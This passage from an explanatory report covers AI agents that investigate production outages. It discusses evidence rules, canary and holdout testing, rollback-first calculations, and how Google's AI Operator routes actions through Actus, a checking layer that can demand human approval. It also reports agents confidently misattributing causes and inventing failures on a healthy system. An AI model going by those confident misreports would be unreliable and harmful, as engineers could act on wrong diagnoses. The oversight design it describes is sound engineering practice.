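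Diviner marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the observations behind that judgment. A query that returns no errors counts against a hypothesis only if it covered the right service and time, and queries that timed out or lacked permission are not counted as evidence. A second agent reviews the proposed conclusion and sends back any unsupported claims. Diviner cannot carry out repairs, so people still decide what to do.

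In cases with a reviewed outcome, Diviner found the exact root cause 45% of the time and pointed engineers in a useful direction 60% of the time. It did worst on failures caused by product experiments, where it found the exact cause 25% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues explain that diagnosing these failures requires a precise history of who was in which experiment, and then checks that separate correlation from causation.

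In a controlled comparison, the same Claude model worked on the same incidents with and without Diviner's procedures. The procedures raised the score for exact diagnosis by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 20. They did not clearly improve the score for how well the evidence supported the agent's claims, which was three points lower with the procedures. The comparison tested all the procedures together, so it does not show whether the rules about evidence produced the gain in diagnosis.

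Incidents handled with Diviner's help also took about 52% less time from detection to repair. Diviner is itself instructed to distrust this kind of correlation. Teams that use the agent may have better monitoring or easier incidents, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that incident mix, staffing and adoption could explain part of the difference.

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, go further in making an agent admit uncertainty. Their system, JustDiag, keeps several hypotheses open and breaks each into claims that evidence could contradict. Specialist agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The system ranks hypotheses by

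Score(h) = Σ_c (support for c − contradiction of c)

where c runs over the claims of hypothesis h. It may end an investigation without a settled answer, in which case it lists the remaining explanations and the next check that would distinguish them.

In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy system load and slow storage. A version of JustDiag without these procedures confidently attributed the incident to overloaded disks. The full version's leading explanation was an application overwhelmed by connections, but it left the case open because a check needed to distinguish between the possible causes was missing. An engineer who trusted the confident answer might have started repairing the disks.

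On 66 real data center incidents, JustDiag's procedures raised the average score for the final diagnosis from 51.0 to 57.7 and the score for the reasoning from 44.0 to 50.5, but investigations took 45% longer. Another language model did the scoring, using accounts written by engineers. The diagnosis score is better evidence because the reasoning score gives credit for recording evidence and alternatives, which JustDiag was designed to do. In a test on ten incidents, removing the competition between hypotheses slightly raised the diagnosis score, from 53.6 to 55.8, so considering competing hypotheses may improve caution more than accuracy.

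An alternative is to give the agent a causal model that someone else maintains. Causely sells a model that combines a live map of a customer's system with general rules about how faults spread, then calculates which root cause best explains the current symptoms. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, report the company's own test, which ran four agents with and without the model on a demonstration shop with 24 services. In its summary, the company reports that root cause accuracy rose from 75% to 100% during an active fault, but those figures also include questions asked while the shop was healthy. With the fault active, three agents improved from five correct answers out of six to six, and the fourth already had all six.

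When the shop was healthy, agents without Causely's model sometimes reported failures that did not exist. Codex, for example, traced old connection errors to a restart 74 minutes earlier and presented the restart as the cause of a current incident. With the model, false alarms stopped for one agent and halved for Codex, but each agent answered only three questions in each condition. The study used one injected fault and reported no significance tests. It also did not compare the model with a simpler aid, such as a map of dependencies, so it does not establish that the causal part made the difference.

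## When should an agent test first, and when may it act without knowing the cause?

Records can rule out some explanations of a failure but often leave more than one, so an agent may have to try something to learn more. Engineers have several kinds of trial that limit the harm by stopping short of the full action on the whole system, and each tests something different.

### Dry runs and shadow mode

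A dry run shows what a command would change without carrying it out. *AI in SRE*, a 2026 white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's operations agents, requires dry runs for any system that an agent can change. The agent, its safety software and human reviewers can then predict how much of the service an action would affect.

A dry run predicts an action's direct effects, such as which servers will stop, but does not test the diagnosis behind the action. Suppose an agent wants to restart a payment service because checkout is slow. The dry run may show that 40 servers would restart ten at a time, leaving 30 to carry the load. The result would be the same if the real fault were a full disk on a database, so it does not support the agent's claim about P(checkout recovers | do(restart)), the probability that checkout recovers if the agent restarts the service.

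A dry run can also miss direct effects that its model of the system leaves out. Before the harmful restart that Sayali Patil described, a dry run that only counted servers would have shown no problem. One that also checked the crowded pool of shared connections might have prevented it.

In shadow mode, an agent investigates live incidents and proposes actions, but operators don't act on its proposals. Engineers compare the proposals with what the operators did and with the cause they eventually found. This is a good test of diagnoses, because the cause of an incident doesn't depend on what the agent would have done next. It is a poor test of actions, because if the operators left an incident alone and the agent proposed a failover, the record contains only the result of leaving it alone.

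Engineers can also test new software by running it alongside the old version, sending it copies of live requests and discarding its replies. This lets them observe the new version's actual errors and response times. But Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on testing changes in production, warns that the copied requests can change the behavior they are meant to measure. If both versions share a cache, each copied request may find data that the original request has just loaded, which makes the cache look more effective than it would be in normal use.

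### Canary releases

A canary release applies a change to a small part of a service for a limited time and compares that part with the rest, called the control. In Google's example, a faulty version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests, so 1% of all requests fail. Operators have to measure the two groups separately, since an overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise.

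A canary is a causal test because its control runs at the same time. Google considers it risky to replace the whole system and compare its metrics before and after, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in those metrics. For a Monday release, for example, that would mean comparing a working day with a weekend. When the canary and control run together, a drop in traffic affects both, so it largely disappears from the difference between them.

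The comparison can still mislead if the two groups differ in some other way. In the kernel rollout described earlier, most machines with the new version could have had unreliable hardware. Choosing the canary machines at random would have made that unlikely in a large enough group. The comparison can also mislead if the measurement period starts before the canary does, as when an agent judges a 30-minute canary by the number of errors in the past hour.

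Comparing restarted servers with untouched ones is harder when they share components. If the restarted servers come back with empty caches and flood a shared database with requests, the untouched servers will slow down too. The two groups may then look similar even though the restart has harmed both. Google therefore recommends checking the service against absolute targets as well as comparing the groups.

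An agent can use a canary for a repair as well as for a release. It can restart one server out of 20 and see whether that server recovers before the others do. It can't do this with an action that affects everything at once, such as switching the only database to its standby.

### Holdouts and sample sizes

A canary usually tests one change on one occasion. To find out whether a kind of action generally works, an agent can use a randomised holdout, in which it acts on most cases and leaves a randomly chosen share alone. Random choice removes every back-door path, so the difference in outcomes between the two groups estimates the action's effect, and the agent doesn't need an E-value.

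For two equal groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, a slightly more exact version of the earlier sample-size formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to 5% two-sided significance and 80% power. The test will give a false positive 5% of the time if the action does nothing, and it will detect the difference 80% of the time if the true rates are p₁ and p₂.

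| Comparison | Rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a badly broken release | 1% and 20% | about 40 |
| Recovery without and with failover | 60% and 72.5% | about 220 |
| Alerts clearing without and with a restart | 70% and 72% | about 8,100 |

A company with ten incidents a week would need 44 weeks to test failover this way. If it withheld failover from only 10% of incidents, the test would take about 1,320 incidents instead of 440, but 132 of them would go without failover instead of 220. If failover raises the recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points, the smaller holdout would mean about 17 fewer recoveries and the larger one about 28 fewer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the incidents are and on whether engineers really don't know which choice is better.

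The formula counts independent cases. A thousand requests to one canary server are not a thousand independent cases if a weak network card on that server could slow them all. Stopping a test after a handful of requests is also unsafe, even when the effect is large, because those requests may not include the kind that triggers the fault.

### Switchback experiments

Holding out individual cases gives a biased answer when the cases affect one another. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new way of setting fares. If only some drivers get it, their behavior can change what happens to the others. The company can instead run a switchback experiment, which treats the whole city as one unit and switches it back and forth between the old fares and the new.

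An operations team could use the same design to test a rule that applies to a whole cluster of servers, such as when to add capacity or how often to retry a failed request. It doesn't suit most repairs, because testing a database fix this way would mean breaking the database again every other hour.

The main difficulty is carryover, the effect of one period on the next. Bojinov and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a temporary fare increase typically takes an hour or two to fade. Suppose a new capacity rule cuts response time by 30 milliseconds, the old and new rules alternate every hour, and for 20 minutes after each switch the system behaves as it did under the previous rule. Hours under the new rule will show two-thirds of the improvement and hours under the old rule will show one-third, so the measured difference will be 10 milliseconds instead of 30.

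*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) recommends discarding the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch. Here, discarding the first 20 minutes of every hour would recover the full 30 milliseconds but leave a third less data.

Alternating treatments on a regular schedule can create a spurious correlation. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, points out that if a company switches between two treatments every hour, the hour from 8 to 9 a.m. always gets the same one, because a day has an even number of hours. The morning peak can then look like an effect of that treatment. Tossing a coin to choose each hour's treatment breaks the link between treatment and time of day.

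Hu also proves that a schedule with random durations can do better than coin tosses. The schedule rarely switches while the effects of the last switch may linger, and is much more likely to switch once they have passed. In long experiments, this lowers the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32%. The proof assumes that these effects end after a fixed time, which the experimenter has to know or estimate.

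Switchback tests are slow because precision depends on the number of assignments. Two weeks of hourly periods provide only 336 assignments, even if the service handles millions of requests in that time.

### The case for acting first

A test that needs 336 periods or 440 incidents takes too long during an outage. Mace (2020) argues in *Generic mitigations* that a team should usually stop the harm before it fully understands the fault. A generic mitigation is an action that helps in many kinds of outage, such as returning to an earlier version, moving traffic elsewhere, adding capacity or blocking a harmful user. Mace reasons that it is very hard to make people understand faults faster, but a team can prepare these actions in advance. An action can work without the right explanation, as it did for the benchmark agents that repaired services after a wrong diagnosis.

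The rollback, a return to the previous version, is probably the most common of these actions. Google Cloud describes the company's policy as "rollbacks are normal". When a team has reason to suspect a new release, it rolls the release back and investigates afterwards. Hurried fixes have often failed or made matters worse, and they take the service further from a state known to work.

A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible even when the release is probably innocent. Suppose a rollback takes 5 minutes and has a 40% chance of ending the outage. Diagnosis takes 20 minutes and always leads to the right fix, which takes 5 more. The average outage is

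Roll back first: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (5 + 20 + 5) = 20 minutes

Diagnose first: 20 + 5 = 25 minutes

The advantage disappears if a wrong rollback does enough harm. If it adds h minutes to the outage, rolling back first takes 20 + 0.6h minutes on average, which exceeds 25 when h is more than about 8. More generally, let r be the time a rollback takes, p the chance that it works, and D the time for diagnosis and repair. Rolling back first is better when

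r + (1 − p)h < pD

If a wrong rollback does no harm, a 20% chance of success is enough to justify acting first in this example. Acting first looks even better if someone else can start the diagnosis during the rollback, because a failed rollback then adds no time and the average falls to 17 minutes.

A rollback is also a test. If the errors continue on the old version, the new one is probably not the cause. When rollbacks are easy, Palcuie recommends rolling back and checking whether errors fall.

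Other failed repairs can be informative too. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which Google's Gemini model proposes a restart, an engineer approves it, and the restart fails. Gemini then finds that no other job in the same group of machines is failing, which suggests that the fault is in the program or its settings rather than the machines. It traces the fault to a recent configuration change in under two minutes. This is a demonstration of a Google product, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show how often such reasoning succeeds.

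### Reversibility and delay

The calculation depends heavily on h, which can change from one hour to the next. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that a rollback may be safe in general but unsafe while a service is receiving new configuration. Frequent releases raise the risk further, because returning to the last good version may undo dozens of changes, including bug fixes and security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this to happen more often as AI writes more code, and favor switches that turn off a single feature.

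Rare disasters also matter. If one wrong rollback in 100 destroys data, and that loss is as bad as 1,000 minutes of outage, the average harm from a wrong rollback rises by the equivalent of 10 minutes of outage, which is enough to make diagnosis the better first step. Mace warns that far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe until they learn otherwise during an outage, and urges teams to practice them.

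Acting first also requires some diagnosis. Mace gives the example of a team that moves traffic away from one copy of a service because a new release has caused errors there. Half an hour later, the next copy receives the same release and fails in the same way. To prevent the second failure, the team needed to know that the release was responsible, but not which line of code was at fault.

An agent should weigh the harm from delay as heavily as the harm from a mistake. If payments have stopped and a rollback is easy to undo, waiting to confirm the cause harms customers and gains little. If an overnight report is running slowly and the proposed remedy is to delete a database, the agent should wait, because the delay does almost no harm and the deletion may be permanent. When an outage is urgent but the obvious remedy is irreversible, a milder action, such as taking a damaged database out of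 service without deleting it, may give the agent time to investigate.

### Google's AI Operator

Google's AI Operator is an agent that responds first to production alerts. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents. It forms and tests hypotheses, then chooses a mitigation. It cannot carry out the mitigation directly, so it sends a request to a separate layer called Actus, which turns the request into a concrete plan and decides whether to allow it.

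Google grades such systems on five levels of autonomy. People do everything at L0, and software monitors and investigates at L1. An L2 agent carries out actions that a person has approved, while an L3 agent can act without approval in well-defined cases. An L4 agent would manage whole incidents, including trying another remedy when the first fails. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

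Before any action, Actus performs a dry run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident, and checks for other actions in progress. It also assesses the risk under current conditions, because moving traffic away from a group of machines may be safe on a quiet day but dangerous at a regional peak. If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades an L3 request to L2 and asks a person to decide. *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser's blog post accompanying the white paper, adds that another system labels past incidents with risk categories, which agents can consult before they act.

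After a mitigation, Actus checks whether it worked, and AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If it does, the agent stops; otherwise, it investigates again and proposes something else. Engineers can also use emergency controls to pause every agent's actions at once.

Most of these steps limit damage without testing whether the agent has found the cause:

| Step | What it establishes | Does it test the causal claim? |
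|---|---|---|
| Testing hypotheses | Which explanations fit the evidence | Yes, as far as the records allow |
| Dry run | What the action would change directly | No |
| Check for other actions | Whether changes would collide | No, but it makes the result easier to interpret |
| Risk assessment | How much harm the action could do now | No |
| Human approval | Whether an engineer accepts the plan | Only if the engineer checks the diagnosis |
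| Watching the alert | Whether the symptom went away | Weakly |

Google also tests its agents every night on recent real incidents, which is similar to shadow mode. A mitigation counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, including the program and version. To create the best reference answers, software suggests which mitigations the engineer applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestions. The test strictly measures whether the agent does what an expert did. But if an engineer restarted a service that was about to recover anyway, the restart could become the reference answer, and an agent that also restarted the service would score well.

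### Why a cleared alert is weak evidence

When an alert clears after an agent acts, the agent has a before-and-after comparison with one case and no control. The service might have recovered anyway, as in the earlier example of self-clearing alerts, or an engineer may have fixed the fault.

How much a cleared alert shows depends on how often alerts clear unaided. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new release caused an alert, and a rollback always clears the alert if so. Let q be the share of other alerts that clear within the waiting period whatever the agent does. Then

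P(release was the cause | alert cleared) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

If q is 10%, a cleared alert raises the probability that the release was the cause from 40% to 87%. If q is 70%, it rises only to 49%. In both cases, an alert that stays on would rule out the release, so here a failed rollback is much more informative than a successful one.

A rollback can also work for a reason unrelated to the old code. It usually restarts the servers, which may clear a memory problem that both versions share. To check, engineers can reinstall the new version on one server after service has recovered. If errors return there but not on a server restarted with the old version, the release is the likely cause.

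AI Operator can reasonably stop when an alert clears, because its first task is to restore service. The risk is in treating the cleared alert as proof that the agent's action fixed the problem, and learning from it. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe feeding reports on past outages back into Gemini to improve later investigations. If a report credits the wrong action, later agents may repeat that action.

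Google has enough incidents to measure the effect of some actions. In a random half of minor incidents, AI Operator could wait five minutes before acting. The share of alerts that cleared during the wait would show how much of its apparent success is due to its actions. A few hundred incidents of one kind would be enough to detect a large effect.

### What Google has measured

Google has already run a randomised comparison (an A/B test) of a tool that suggests a likely cause and some ways to check it, but leaves the repair to a human engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the tool reduced the average time to mitigation by 10%. This is good evidence that the suggestions save time, but the white paper gives no details beyond that figure, and the test did not measure how often the suggested cause was right.

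The company reports a larger reduction, about 44%, for dashboards that gather the evidence for each incident automatically. This figure is for "supported incidents", which may be easier to resolve than others, and the company does not describe a randomised comparison. Automatic detection also increased the number of findings by 195%, but more findings are useful only if enough of them are relevant.

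According to the white paper, AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. The paper shows one correct diagnosis and one wrong one, but does not report how often the agent's mitigations worked or did harm.

### Kiro's read-mostly agent

The Amazon team behind Kiro has given its agent much less power, and people make the decisions. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's replies were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity-scaling problem and recommended a next step. The engineer on duty read the evidence and sent a one-sentence reply.

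Each claim in such a diagnosis links to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the agent asks models from three companies and gathers more data if they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all three models may make the same mistake, as new engineers and Claude did when they misread Anthropic's cache graph.

A fast diagnosis weakens the case for acting first. In the rollback example, a 13.6-minute diagnosis followed by a five-minute fix would take 18.6 minutes, while rolling back first would take about 16 on average. Diagnosing first would be better if the diagnosis took less than 7.5 minutes and was correct.

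A read-only agent can still cause harm. Engineers may act on its wrong diagnosis, and its memory can carry a mistake into later sessions. The Kiro team stores each correction and gives it to every later session. Somarouthu admits that the program that collects these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending.

Both companies rely on engineers to catch bad proposals in serious incidents, and it is unclear how well engineers will do this once agents handle the routine ones. Palcuie worries that engineers who only approve a rollback learn little from it, and that junior staff will lose the easier incidents they now train on. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think preserving manual skills that cannot keep up with the growing volume of changes is counterproductive, and want engineers to design safeguards and check reference answers instead. But AI Operator hands over the cases it cannot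 solve, and Actus asks for approval when the risk is high, so engineers will still need to judge a diagnosis in the hardest incidents.
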